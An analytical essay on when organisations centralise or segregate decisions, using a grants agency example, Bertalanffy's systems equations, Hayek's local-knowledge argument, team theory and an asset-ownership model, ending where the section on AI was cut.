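# Centralised and segregated decision-making in hierarchical systems, and when integration concentrates control

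## What centralised, segregated and integrated mean

In centralised decision-making, one part of a system makes the decisions that bind the whole. In segregated decision-making, each part directs its own affairs and has little influence on the others. Most armies, firms, churches and ministries fall somewhere between the two, and most have ranks. Systems theorists and economists have both studied what moves an organisation towards one or the other, sometimes using different terms.

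"Integration" is the most confusing of the three terms because it has two meanings. In systems theory it usually means that the parts of a system affect one another. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use it for the case in which a superior, rather than a subordinate, holds the right to decide. Integration in their sense concentrates decision rights by definition, but integration in the systems-theory sense may or may not concentrate control. Here the term means the degree to which what happens in one part of a system affects the others, whether or not one part dominates.

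### An agency with ten regional offices

Imagine a public agency that pays grants for repairing damp and unsafe homes. It has a head office and ten regional offices. Householders apply to their regional office, an inspector visits, somebody decides whether to pay and how much, and the agency pays any approved grant. The government gives the agency a fixed sum each year, which head office divides among the regions.

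Parent's *The Living Systems Theory of James Grier Miller* defines a *system* as a set of interacting units with relationships among them. The agency fits this definition, if only because money that one region spends is unavailable to the others.

*Hierarchy* can refer to containment or to command. In his general theory of living systems, James Grier Miller ranked systems partly by containment, with organs consisting of cells and societies consisting of organisations. Head office is above the regional offices by command but not by containment, since all eleven are parts of the agency. *Educational Systems Theory*, a set of definitions for the study of schools, illustrates an order of command with a principal who gives directives to teachers, who give directives to students. The order depends on the relation used, and ranking the agency by who knows most about a given house would put the inspector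 first. Since the question here is who decides, a hierarchy means an order of command.

A *decider* is the part of a system that receives information from the other parts and issues decisions that direct them. An *echelon* is one level in a ranked series of deciders within the same system. The agency has two echelons, a grants committee at head office and ten regional managers below it. Inspectors who only report what they find do not form a third, because they direct nobody. Miller and Miller write in *The Earth as a System* that the highest echelon usually has "some degree of control" over the rest, while lower echelons handle more specific and more local matters. "Some degree" could mean almost any amount of control, and a chart of the echelons does not show how much the highest one has.

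The agency is centralised if the grants committee decides every application. It is segregated if each regional manager decides by her own criteria and from her own budget, without regard to the other nine. Real agencies tend to mix the two. Head office might set the maximum grant and let the managers decide freely below it. It therefore makes more sense to ask who takes a particular kind of decision than whether a body is centralised. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about companies, where directors have wide powers but shareholders keep the formal right to decide a few matters, such as a merger, a change of charter or the election of directors.

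Whoever decides has to know something about the houses. *Local knowledge is* what people on the spot know about particular circumstances. An inspector may know that one builder's quotes always run high, or that a certain cellar floods only when the wind is in the west, but only some of this gets into her report. The *completeness* of a report is the share of the decision-relevant variation in local conditions that it conveys. If the agency's form records the size of a house, its age and the builder's quote, and these account for 60 per cent of the differences between houses that ought to affect the grant, the form's completeness is 60 per cent. Even a long report has a completeness of zero if nothing in it bears on the grant.

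*Delay* is the time between a change in local conditions and a decision that takes account of it. It includes any wait before a report is sent or acted on, as well as the time the report takes to arrive. If a storm takes off a roof on 1 March, the inspector visits and emails her report on 10 March, and the committee decides what to do at its next meeting on 31 March, the delay is thirty days, even though the email took only seconds.

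### Four properties that come apart

Having ranks, having one decider, being integrated and having control concentrated in one part are four different properties, though people often treat them as the same. *Concentration of control* is how much a system's outcomes depend on the choices of one part.

Some of the confusion comes from the theory itself. *Living System (Miller)*, a page of the International Society for the Systems Sciences, quotes Miller's definition of a living system, in which a decider controls the entire system and causes its components to interact. The definition adds, "Without such interaction under decider control there is no system." Miller and Miller warn against taking this to mean that every integrated living system is centrally controlled. They write that a living system need not have a single executive component, and that coordination and control are decentralised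 in many systems. Their decider is a function that several components may share. That is a reasonable way to define a function, but a poor way to find out whether one office runs the other ten, because every living system has a decider in this sense. In this report, a decider is always a particular part, and a system may have several.

A system can have clear ranks without the top rank making most of the decisions. In a school with a head teacher, heads of department and classroom teachers, the classroom teacher may decide alone how long to spend on fractions, which pupil needs help and what mark an essay deserves, and those decisions make up most of what the school does. The same happens in bodies whose members are countries. By Miller's definition, such a body has a decider above its members' governments, but Miller judged, in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Living Systems Theory* quotes,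 that the member nations are almost always more powerful than that decider.

A system with a single decider can have only one echelon. On a fishing boat, for example, the skipper chooses where to fish and when to turn for home, and the three deckhands direct nobody. Miller and Miller would class this crew as a group, because in their scheme an organisation has at least two echelons.

A system can be centralised without being integrated. For example, someone may own five holiday cottages in five countries and set every rent and choose every tenant herself. A burst pipe in one cottage does not affect the other four unless the repair uses up the money for all of them. A shared budget is often what makes separate parts start to affect one another.

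Integration without a single decider is just as common. When one driver brakes on a busy ring road, a queue forms behind her, and drivers further back turn off and fill the side streets. Each driver's actions affect many others, but nobody is directing the traffic. Miller and Miller describe ecological communities in a similar way, as bacteria, plants and animals linked in a food web that is organised far more by flows of matter and energy than by flows of information. Plants depend on the nitrogen that soil bacteria fix, and animals depend on the plants, but no member of the web makes decisions for the rest.

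Among people, the link usually consists of messages. Krippendorff (1986), in *A Dictionary of Cybernetics*, describes communication as what integrates individuals into groups, communities and societies. His entry on aggregation also suggests a rough test for integration. He writes that adding up the properties of separate units describes the whole fairly when the units are sufficiently independent and similar, but misleads when they have an organisation that a sum does not express. If the agency's ten regions are segregated, its backlog is the sum of ten separate backlogs, and each would stay the same if the other nine offices closed. If the regions lend one another inspectors in busy months, closing one office changes the backlog in the rest. The agency is then more integrated, even though the ten managers may have arranged all the lending by telephone without head office knowing.

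Control can also become concentrated in a part that has no rank and no right to direct anyone. On a small island with one ferry, the council, the school, the hotel and the shop each run their own affairs, and the ferry company doesn't give any of them orders. But when it moves the morning sailing from eight to ten, the school day, the deliveries and the hotel's checkout time all move too. No change the hotel makes would affect the ferry as much.

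The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy called such an element a *leading part*, meaning one whose changes strongly affect all the others while theirs have little effect on it. The ferry company is a leading part, and control is also concentrated in it because it chooses its timetable. A part can also lead without choosing anything. Suppose that all ten regional offices pay their grants through one computer at head office. When the computer breaks down, payments stop everywhere, but nothing that happens in a regional office has much effect on the computer. The computer is therefore a leading part, but whether control is concentrated depends on who can choose how it works and when it runs.

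### Who signs and who decides

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision. *Effective control* is the ability to determine the outcome, whoever holds the formal right.

Suppose the law gives each of an agency's ten regional managers the power to decide grants to householders in her region. In practice, head office reviews every file and recommends a sum, and for three years the managers have approved that sum every time. Head office therefore effectively decides the grants in all ten regions, even though the managers formally hold that power.

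Formal authority is fairly easy to trace. In the ideal type of a bureaucracy, which Krippendorff takes from the sociologist Max Weber, powers belong to the office and not to the person who holds it, so anyone can check the rulebook to see who may sign. Effective control is harder to trace because it depends on what would have happened if head office had recommended a different sum. The manager's perfect record of agreement suggests that head office has control, but she may have worked through each file and arrived at the same figure. Head office has effective control if she would have signed the different sum, whereas she has kept a good part of that control if she would have refused. In an intermediate case, head office has learned what she will not accept and recommends only sums that she will sign. Her power to refuse then affects every grant in the region, but this is hard to observe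 because she never has to refuse.

Aghion and Tirole, who call effective control "real authority", use differences in information to explain why someone with the right to decide might let another person do it. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she won't if he is much better informed and they want similar enough things, because she might choose something worse. In most of their examples, effective control therefore moves down the hierarchy. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Similarly, a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

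In the grants agency, control has slipped the other way, from the regions up to head office, but the same explanation could apply. Head office sees files from all ten regions and can tell whether a quote is out of line. The manager sees only her own region's files, so she defers. Alternatively, she may know that a recommendation is wrong and sign it anyway because head office decides on her promotion. Better information would give her back control if she defers because she lacks it, but not if she defers because she is afraid.

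### The claim and its three conditions

If superiors approve whatever their subordinates send up because they lack information, then a superior who learns more can take back control. This reasoning underlies the claim to be examined, that faster and fuller information flow to a single decision-maker concentrates control there.

The grants agency shows why the claim is attractive. Suppose the grants committee now has the last word on every application. It receives only a quarterly summary from each region, and it approves what the managers propose because it has no basis for doing anything else. Then the agency buys a records system that sends every inspector's findings to head office the same day, with photographs and quotes. The committee can now compare roofs in different regions, notice that one manager is generous, and cut her grants, so outcomes that used to depend on ten people start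 to depend on one committee.

The records system might also let the ten managers read one another's files. Each of them could then make the comparison herself, and the regions would become more integrated without any gain to head office. The claim that integration concentrates control applies to information that flows to a single decider, and even then only if three conditions hold.

- Information arrives. The committee needs reports that are recent enough and complete enough to decide on. A photograph of a roof travels well. What the inspector knows about the builder may never get into the file.
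- The centre can process it. If each region sends in 300 applications a week, the committee has 3,000 to decide, and at ten minutes each that is 500 hours of work. A committee that cannot find the hours will sign files unread, which hands effective control back to whoever prepared them.
- Its orders are carried out. Regional staff have to pay the sum that the committee chose, on the terms that it set. The economist Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, held that a worker accepts a boss's choice only within a certain range of actions, the worker's "area of acceptance". Outside that range staff may stall, reinterpret the order or refuse it.

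AI may change all three conditions at once. The telephone brought reports in sooner, but people still had to assess them and carry out the decisions. An AI system might read every file on the day it arrives, assess all 3,000 applications, and issue the payments and refusals that staff once had to agree to issue. That would remove several of the usual obstacles to running everything from one office, which is partly why some people fear that a small group could use AI to seize power.

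## How one part of a system comes to lead the rest

A records system can shift control to the grants committee only if the committee affects the regions more than they affect it. Bertalanffy described this unequal influence mathematically in *General System Theory* (1968), in a chapter that draws on his papers from 1945 to 1950. With his equations, one can examine how strongly the parts of a system affect one another separately from whether one part has most of the effect.

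### A rule for how each part changes

Bertalanffy gives each element of a system a quantity, Q, whose rate of change depends on all the quantities in the system.

Take three of the agency's regional offices, A, B and C, and let Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ be the number of undecided applications that each has above its usual level. For small departures from the usual level, the equation for office A is roughly

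dQ₁/dt = a₁₁Q₁ + a₁₂Q₂ + a₁₃Q₃

The left side is the speed at which A's excess grows or shrinks, in applications per week. The coefficient a₁₂ is the amount each extra application at B adds to A's excess per week, perhaps because B has borrowed an inspector from A. The coefficient a₁₁ determines how A's excess changes without influence from B and C. If it is −1, the excess shrinks at a weekly rate equal to its own size, leaving about 37 per cent after a week. B and C have equations of the same form, so nine coefficients describe the three offices. Bertalanffy's full equations also contain squares and products of the quantities, which matter when an office is far from its usual level.

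He acknowledges that the equations leave out the elements' positions in space and any dependence on the system's past. Every effect therefore starts at once, without the delay of a real report.

### What a system loses when its parts separate

If all nine coefficients are nonzero, a change in any one backlog changes the other two, and in Bertalanffy's terms the system behaves as a whole. If the six coefficients that link different offices are zero, the agency's backlog is the sum of three separate ones, which Bertalanffy calls independence, or physical summativity. His example is three electrical conductors. Each has its own charge while they are insulated, but once wires connect them, the charge on each depends on the whole arrangement.

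A system may also change gradually from a whole into a set of independent parts. Bertalanffy calls this *progressive segregation*, in which the coefficients that link different elements fall towards zero over time. His main example is the embryo. If a biologist divides a sea urchin embryo early enough, each half can develop into a complete animal. Later, each region can form only one organ, and does so whatever happens elsewhere. He sees a similar change in human communities, where at first almost anybody can do almost any job and later each member specialises.

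Bertalanffy thinks that progress is possible only through such specialisation, but that a system loses its ability to regulate itself as its parts specialise. He argues that a system recovers from a disturbance because its parts respond to one another. Once they stop responding, each process continues regardless of the others. Specialised parts are also harder to replace, so losing one may cause the whole system to fail.

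The point about replacement is convincing, but the point about recovery holds only for some systems. Three unconnected offices whose own coefficients are all −1 still recover, because each clears its own excess. Connecting them may slow their recovery. If each of the six links is 0.3, an excess that all three offices share equally shrinks by 0.4 of its size per week instead of by its full size, because each office's excess adds to the others'.

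Segregation does prevent recovery when a part cannot recover alone. Suppose A's own coefficient is +0.2, because applicants who have waited too long phone to complain, which takes up staff time. Without help, an excess of 100 applications at A grows to about 740 in ten weeks. If B lends A inspectors whenever A falls behind, each extra application at A adds 0.6 a week to B's backlog, and each extra application at B, which reflects inspectors on loan, takes 0.6 a week off A's. If B's own coefficient is −1, A's excess then falls to about 13 in ten weeks. The two offices regulate each other without anyone having to be in charge.

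### Leading parts and triggers

In Bertalanffy's equations, a leading part is an element whose coefficients are large in every equation, while those of the other elements are much smaller or zero. Office A would be a leading part if it trained all the agency's inspectors and the other offices did nothing for A or for each other. Problems at A would then affect B and C, but those at B would not spread.

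Bertalanffy calls a leading part a *trigger* if the coefficients in its own equation are small, so that a slight change in it considerably changes the whole system. For example, turning a railway signal red takes hardly any energy but stops a train of several hundred tonnes.

A leading part may form gradually, a process Bertalanffy calls *progressive centralisation*. He writes that it often accompanies progressive segregation, so that most of the links in a system fade while those from one part remain or grow. In simple animals with a diffuse nervous system, the parts of that system are largely equal, while in more complex animals the higher centres dominate. Experimenters can produce a two-headed hydra (a small freshwater animal), and its heads may fight over a water flea even though the food goes to the same stomach either way. Bertalanffy defines an individual as a centred system, but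 adds that real organisms only approach this state.

### The same influence, spread out or concentrated

In the earlier example, three offices each clear their own excess, with coefficients of −1. In the segregated arrangement, all six links between offices are zero. In the mutual arrangement, each link is 0.3. In the centred arrangement, A affects B and C with a coefficient of 0.9 each, and the other four links are zero. The sum of the links is a rough measure of integration. Suppose one office then receives 100 extra applications every week until all three backlogs settle at new levels.

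| | Segregated | Mutual | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six links | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A's share of that sum | – | one third | all |
| Excess at A, B and C if the extra work goes to A | 100, 0, 0 | 135, 58, 58 | 100, 90, 90 |
| Excess at A, B and C if the extra work goes to B | 0, 100, 0 | 58, 135, 58 | 0, 100, 0 |

By this measure the mutual and centred offices are equally integrated. In the mutual arrangement, which office gets the extra work makes no difference to the agency as a whole. In the centred arrangement, extra work at A causes nearly twice as much trouble at B and C as at A itself, whereas extra work at B affects no other office. If A were also a trigger, with its own coefficient at −0.1, ten extra applications a week at A would do as much damage as a hundred would otherwise.

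Integration therefore allows one part to lead but does not imply that any part does. Some integration is necessary, because a part cannot lead others that it does not affect. The holiday cottages fit this rule if their owner counts as the sixth part of the system, since she affects the other five. They may look like an exception only if one leaves her out.

The two properties can also change separately over time. If the mutual offices become the centred ones, A's share of the influence rises from a third to the whole while the total stays at 1.8. If instead A's two links rise to 0.9 and the other four stay at 0.3, both rise, with the total reaching 3.0 and A's share 60 per cent. To tell whether one office has come to dominate an organisation, an observer needs to know which way the influence runs, not only that the offices affect one another more than they used to.

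### A decider also has to receive

In the centred arrangement, A has all the influence in the system but receives no information about what happens at B or C. The tide leads a fishing harbour in the same sense, because it determines when every boat can leave and no boat affects the tide.

A decider cannot work like this, because it has to receive information as well as send out decisions. Miller's *Living Systems* (1978) lists 19 subsystems whose processes are essential for life in systems ranging from cells to bodies made up of nations. Nine of these subsystems, including the decider, handle only information.

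The other eight subsystems handle information passing between the decider and the outside world. A table from the National Space Society applies Miller's scheme to the crew of a space capsule, with the captain as decider. One crew member receives messages from the ground, another explains any that are in code, and the crew's memory is spread across everyone aboard. The captain therefore relies on information that other people have received, decoded and remembered, and could be misled by it.

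Under Miller's definition, which ISSS quotes, a living system may rely on other systems for functions it lacks, but it must make its own decisions. By this definition, even a large regional office that leaves every decision to head office would be a component of the agency rather than a living system in its own right.

*Cybernetics as the science of decision making* presents a decision as a controller's correction of a deviation from a goal. We can add such a controller to the three-part example by now making A head office and its quantity the overtime it has approved above the usual amount. Each extra application at B or C raises the overtime by 0.45 a week, and each unit of overtime reduces each backlog by 0.45 a week. All three parts keep their coefficients of −1, and the sizes of the links again add up to 1.8.

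If B receives 100 extra applications every week, its backlog now settles 86 above its usual level instead of 100. But C's backlog ends up 14 below its usual level, because head office approves the same overtime for both offices even though C doesn't need any. Head office could correct this if it had better information about which office was behind.

Head office's share of the total influence is now only half, because the reports it receives count as influence that B and C have on it. But B and C affect each other only through head office, so if head office can choose how much overtime to approve, it has more control than its share suggests. This seriously limits the model as a guide to power, because the more closely a decider listens to the other parts, the less it looks like a leading part, even if it still decides everything.

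### Nearly separate parts

Bertalanffy complained that scientists had often recognised only two extremes, independent elements and equal elements that all interact. Herbert Simon described an important intermediate case in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if it consists of groups whose members interact strongly, while the interactions between groups are weak but not negligible.

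Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room become almost equally warm within hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has the same temperature.

Offices can behave in the same way. Suppose two offices in the north and two in the south pass files from the busier to the less busy. Between offices in the same region, the weekly flow equals the difference in their backlogs, but between offices in different regions it is a twentieth of the difference. After a week, the gap between the two northern offices has shrunk to 12 per cent of its original size, while the gap between north and south is still 82 per cent of its original size.

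Over a few days, each region can nearly ignore the other. Over several months, the other region's total backlog matters, but not how the two offices there divide the work. Simon drew this conclusion for nearly decomposable systems in general. A head office that only balances work between north and south could therefore manage with one figure from each region, whereas one that decides individual applications would need the files.

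Near-decomposability alone does not determine which part of a system leads. The weak links between the regions might run equally in both directions, or all run from north to south, in which case the north would slowly come to lead. Dividing an organisation into nearly separate groups may be a useful political safeguard, but only if no single group controls the remaining links.

### Embryos, brains and firms

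Bertalanffy applied the same equations to embryos and nervous systems, so it is fair to ask whether anything about a firm follows from them. He expected this objection and rejected analogies as "scientifically worthless", by which he meant superficial likenesses without common causes or common laws, such as the comparison of a forest with an organism. He defended what he called *homologies*, in which the causes differ but the laws have the same form. For example, physicists can correctly calculate the flow of heat as if heat were a substance, although no such substance exists. A full explanation also requires the specific laws that hold for the object in question.

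Some of his comparisons do well by this standard. Money at compound interest and bacteria with plenty of food both grow by a constant percentage per unit of time, and anyone can check this by counting. His comparison of leading parts is weaker, because he gives no measured coefficients for an embryo, a brain or a society. He also concedes that there are few simple equations, so scientists are bound to use the same ones in unrelated fields. Some of the likeness may therefore come from this limited choice of equations.

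A single possible counterexample is enough to show that integration does not imply concentration, and the three mutual offices are one, whether or not embryos are like firms. But the claim that firms tend to centralise as they develop, as embryos and nervous systems do, depends on that likeness, which Bertalanffy has not established. He claims, for instance, that a social structure has to group around certain individuals to be distinct from others. Yet the speakers of Icelandic are a distinct community and constantly affect how one another speak, without grouping around anyone in particular.

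Miller shared Bertalanffy's ambition but wanted hypotheses that could be tested. In *Living systems*, Miller (1965) proposed 165 that might hold at two or more levels, such as the cell and the organisation, and said their value depended on empirical support. In *Applications of Living Systems Theory*, Miller and Miller (1992) add that measurements at different levels need compatible units, or two different curves may look identical.

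One hypothesis is that a system with several deciders above it decides more slowly the more their commands conflict. Lewis (1981) tested this with a computer game in which people defended their ships and attacked an enemy's. Five officers of equal rank gave commands such as "fire", "scan" or "wait", and the players could act only on a command that at least one officer had given. The officers' disagreement varied from none to total. Some people played alone and others in groups of three, and each game lasted 40 turns.

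Miller and Miller report highly significant results for both individuals and groups, and conclude that these support the hypothesis. However, the score they describe measured success in battle rather than speed, and the game made success more likely when more officers agreed. The experiment also compared individuals with groups of three playing the same game, and these are much more alike than an embryo and a firm.

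## How fast and how completely information reaches the centre

The grants committee can take decisions over from the regions only if it learns enough about the houses in time. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic reasons for doubting that any centre can do this for a whole economy. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, he was mainly answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued in the 1930s and early 1940s that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Lange and Lerner were answering Ludwig von Mises, who held that planners could not allocate factories and machines efficiently without real market prices for them, and that such prices required private owners.

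Hayek pointed out that everybody plans, so the dispute was about whether one authority or many separate people should do the planning. He thought the answer depended on whether it was easier to put everything people know at the disposal of one authority or to give each person the extra knowledge he needs to fit his plans to other people's. Both halves of this comparison matter equally, though most later discussion of his essay concerns the first.

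### What a planner could not know

Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought people also rely on a great deal of knowledge about "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. The shipper needs to know that a certain ship is leaving with room to spare, rather than any special theory of shipping, and that information is worthless once the ship has sailed.

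Statistics omit such knowledge because adding things up means treating them as alike even when they differ in place or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. If the ten regions report 4,000 damp houses between them, head office cannot tell which ones have a rotten beam. Totals also hide how much people are deciding, so a planner who watches them may conclude that there is little to decide. Hayek observed that totals are much steadier than the details behind them, but only because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver.

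Some local knowledge is also hard to write down. Hayek noted how much people have to learn in any job after their theoretical training. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call part of this knowledge tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot easily put it into words.

Hayek made the same point against a third economist, Joseph Schumpeter, who had written that consumers who value goods thereby also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that this follows only for someone who also knows all the conditions of supply, and nobody does. The facts may imply a single best plan, but a planner who does not have them cannot work it out.

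Hayek concluded that the people familiar with the circumstances must make the ultimate decisions. His argument about statistics has weakened somewhat since 1945, because a head office that receives photographs and a quote for every house does not depend on totals. His arguments about change and tacit knowledge still apply, but more to some decisions than to others. Hayek also left more room for a centre than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that unique information is useful only if the decisions are left to the person who has it "or are made with his active coöperation". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote this sentence but omit the last clause. An inspector who phones head office about a builder's suspicious quotes is cooperating in this way.

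The "man on the spot", as Hayek called him, still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek relied on prices to convey it. Suppose a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and people who use tin economise on it or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Most of these users never learn the cause, and nobody has given an order. The tin market is therefore highly integrated and has no decider. Hayek did not claim that prices work perfectly, and he admitted that they work less well when rigid. Prices also help little inside the grants agency, where the regions do not buy from one another and have to send reports instead.

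### How much the centre needs to know

Hayek did not say how late or incomplete a report can be before head office does worse than the people on the spot. A simple illustration in the manner of team theory gives one answer. Team theory studies decision-makers who share a goal but may have different information, and Marschak and Radner set it out in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958).

Two neighbouring regional offices hire roofers by the day, and the usual rate is £200. The best rate for a region rises when roofers are scarce there and falls when they are idle. But the offices also need to pay similar rates, because if one pays much more, roofers will leave their jobs in the other region. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which the best local rates exceed £200, and let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts by which the actual rates exceed it. The agency's loss is

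(a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + δ(a₁ − a₂)²

The first two terms are the squared misfits to local conditions. The third is the squared gap between the two rates, multiplied by δ, which sets how much the gap matters. Assume that x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean zero and the same variance, V.

Suppose δ is 3 and roofers become scarce in the first region, where the best rate rises to £240, while the best rate in the second region stays at £200.

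| What happens | First region pays | Second region pays | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither office reacts | £200 | £200 | 1,600 |
| Each office matches its own conditions and ignores the gap | £240 | £200 | 4,800 |
| Each office knows only its own conditions but allows for the gap | £210 | £200 | 1,200 |
| One decider knows the conditions in both regions | £223 | £217 | 686 |

In the third row, the first office raises its rate by only £10 because the second does not know about the shortage and will not raise its own. A decider who knows about both regions can raise both rates, which spreads the misfit and nearly closes the gap.

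The same reasoning works for any conditions. When an office that knows only its own region moves towards its best local rate, it reduces its misfit but widens the expected gap between the offices. It expects the other office to pay the usual rate on average, so it does best by moving 1/(1+δ) of the way from that rate towards its best local rate. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that proportional rules of this kind are optimal when the variables follow normal distributions and the loss is quadratic, as it is here. Other researchers later proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method of finding the best rules stays practical as such problems grow.

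With this rule, the two offices' average loss is

2V × δ/(1+δ)

Now suppose that the centre sets both rates and knows a share r of the variation in both regions' conditions. It cannot respond to the rest, which costs 2V(1−r) whatever it orders. For the part it knows, it can do as well as a fully informed decider, whose average loss is 2V × δ/(1+2δ). The centre's total is therefore

2V(1−r) + 2Vr × δ/(1+2δ)

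This is smaller than the offices' loss when

r > (1+2δ)/(1+δ)²

If δ is 3, the threshold is 7/16, or about 0.44. The centre can therefore do better than the offices while knowing less than half of what they know about their own regions, because it can coordinate the two rates. If δ is zero, the threshold is 1, and the centre can at best equal the offices.

How independent the two regions are also matters. If one storm usually hits both, each office can guess what the other is facing, so the offices do better even without reports.

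### Delay and completeness

The share r depends on how much a report conveys and how old it is when the centre acts. Let q be its completeness, d the delay in days and ρ the persistence of local conditions, meaning the correlation between one day's conditions and the next day's. If ρ is 0.9 and the best rate is £40 above normal today, it will on average be £36 above normal tomorrow. After d days the correlation has fallen to ρ^d. The share of the variation that an old value explains is the square of the correlation, so a centre that relies on the latest report knows

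r = qρ^(2d)

With q and ρ both at 0.9, a one-day delay gives an r of 0.73, well above the threshold of 0.44. A five-day delay gives 0.31, which is below the threshold, so the offices do better. The two arrangements perform equally well at a delay of about 3.4 days.

This limit changes a great deal with δ, as the following figures for the same reports and the same persistence illustrate.

| δ | Share the centre needs to know | Delay below which the centre does better |
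|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 days |
| 3 | 0.44 | 3.4 days |
| 10 | 0.17 | 7.8 days |

Persistence, ρ, matters as much. If δ stays at 3 but ρ rises to 0.99, head office can wait about 36 days and still do better than the offices. If ρ is 0.5, it can wait only about twelve hours. A monthly return can therefore be quick enough for one decision even though an email that arrives within seconds may be too slow for another.

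Speed cannot make up for an incomplete report. If a report form conveys only 40 per cent of what matters, r cannot exceed 0.4, even when the form arrives instantly. A faster network would give a head office in this position no advantage over its regions, though a better form might. For the same reason, tacit knowledge is a more serious obstacle than distance.

The calculation favours the offices by assuming that they know their own conditions perfectly. If each office notices only 70 per cent of the variation in its region, and head office has its own source of information, such as a national register of roofers' bookings, the threshold falls to 0.31, and even a five-day delay is just short enough. But if head office learns only what the offices tell it, it misses the same variation they do, so their ignorance gives it no advantage.

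### When the offices report to each other

So far, each office has known nothing about the other. Suppose instead that each sends the other a copy of every report it sends to head office, and that the copies arrive as quickly as the originals. With both reports, each office can work out the rates head office would have ordered and pay those, so the offices never need to do worse than head office.

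The offices can usually do better, because each also knows what the form left out and what has happened in its region since it sent the report. Each office can start from the rate that the two reports imply and move 1/(1+δ) of the way towards what its additional information indicates. The average losses below are for δ = 3, on a scale where the loss is 100 when neither office reacts.

| | One-day delay | Five-day delay |
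|---|---|---|
| Offices that do not exchange reports | 75 | 75 |
| Centre | 58 | 82 |
| Offices that exchange reports | 52 | 65 |

As reports become faster and more complete, the centre and the offices that exchange reports both approach a loss of 43, the lowest possible. Better communication therefore removes the advantage of being on the spot, but in this example it never gives the centre an advantage.

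Head office could get the same results as the exchanging offices without any links between offices. It would collect the reports, send each office a rate, and let the office depart from that rate by a quarter of any new difference it noticed. This arrangement lies between centralised and segregated decision-making, and it works better than pure centralisation whenever reports are late or incomplete.

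Fast communication therefore favours a single decider only if having several deciders has some other drawback. One possible drawback is that connecting offices directly to one another takes more links than connecting each to a hub. Ten offices need 45 direct links, one for each pair, but only ten links to a hub. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who count each pair in both directions, get 90 direct links, and they regard the hub's lower cost as one of the attractions of centralisation. This was a good argument when every link needed a clerk or a telephone line. With a shared database, ten offices can read one another's reports through ten connections, and the people who maintain the database do not have to decide anything.

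Conflicting aims are a stronger reason. Team theory assumes that everyone wants the same thing, but Groves pointed out in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that employees far down a large hierarchy may have quite different objectives from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders know too little to monitor them. If each office cares only about its own region, it will match local conditions and ignore the gap, as in the second row of the first table. The average loss is then 300, three times what it would be if neither office reacted. Exchanging reports does not help, because neither office has any interest in the other's. With a centre whose reports are five days old, the average loss would be only 82, although offices with their own aims may also distort those reports.

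The offices may also be unable to use what they receive. If there are ten offices, each would have to read reports from the other nine, and a small office may not have the staff to do that. Each would also have to trust that the others were using the same reports and the same rule.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that powerful AI will favour centralised control. Their model is about who owns assets. Ownership matters because a contract cannot cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open.

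A headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café, first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what people in her neighbourhood like to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join the business one at a time. A manager who owns her café can earn something from it even if headquarters walks away, so she has more reason to invest. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can direct them together.

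Two numbers describe this trade-off. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how much more productive effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. The local autonomy parameter, α, is how productive a manager's effort is when she runs her café alone, as a share of how productive it is when she and headquarters run it together.

A manager joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders. If she owns her café, her effort is worth α in those cases, whereas if headquarters owns it, her effort is worth nothing. In a sixth of the orders she joins just after headquarters and before the other manager. There her effort is worth 1 if she owns her café and λ if headquarters owns both. In the remaining third she joins last, when all the assets are present whoever owns them. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to invest if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies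 to

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.4, the condition holds when λ exceeds 2.2, meaning that coordination more than doubles the productivity of a manager's effort. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may be better even when λ is somewhat lower, because headquarters also invests more when it owns the cafés.

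The result reverses if managers cannot pass on their local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café is worthless to anyone who lacks its local knowledge. Without the second manager, headquarters cannot use the second café to make the first manager's effort more productive, even if it owns that café. In the comparison, 1 therefore replaces λ, while the manager who owns her café keeps her α/2. Local ownership then gives the better result however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion.

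In this model, knowledge either reaches the centre in full or not at all. The centre can have the advantage well before it knows everything in the roofing example, where knowledge can be partly transferred.

A more questionable assumption is that the two managers cannot do business with each other unless headquarters takes part. This excludes the lateral links that did so well in the roofing example. If the managers could join forces, and running both cafés together multiplied the productivity of their effort by the same λ, each would have a partner to fall back on. Repeating the comparison with this change gives

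λ > (1+2α)/(1−α)

With α at 0.4, central ownership is now better only if λ exceeds 3, up from 2.2. Part of its original advantage came from leaving the managers nobody else to work with.

### What AI changes in the model

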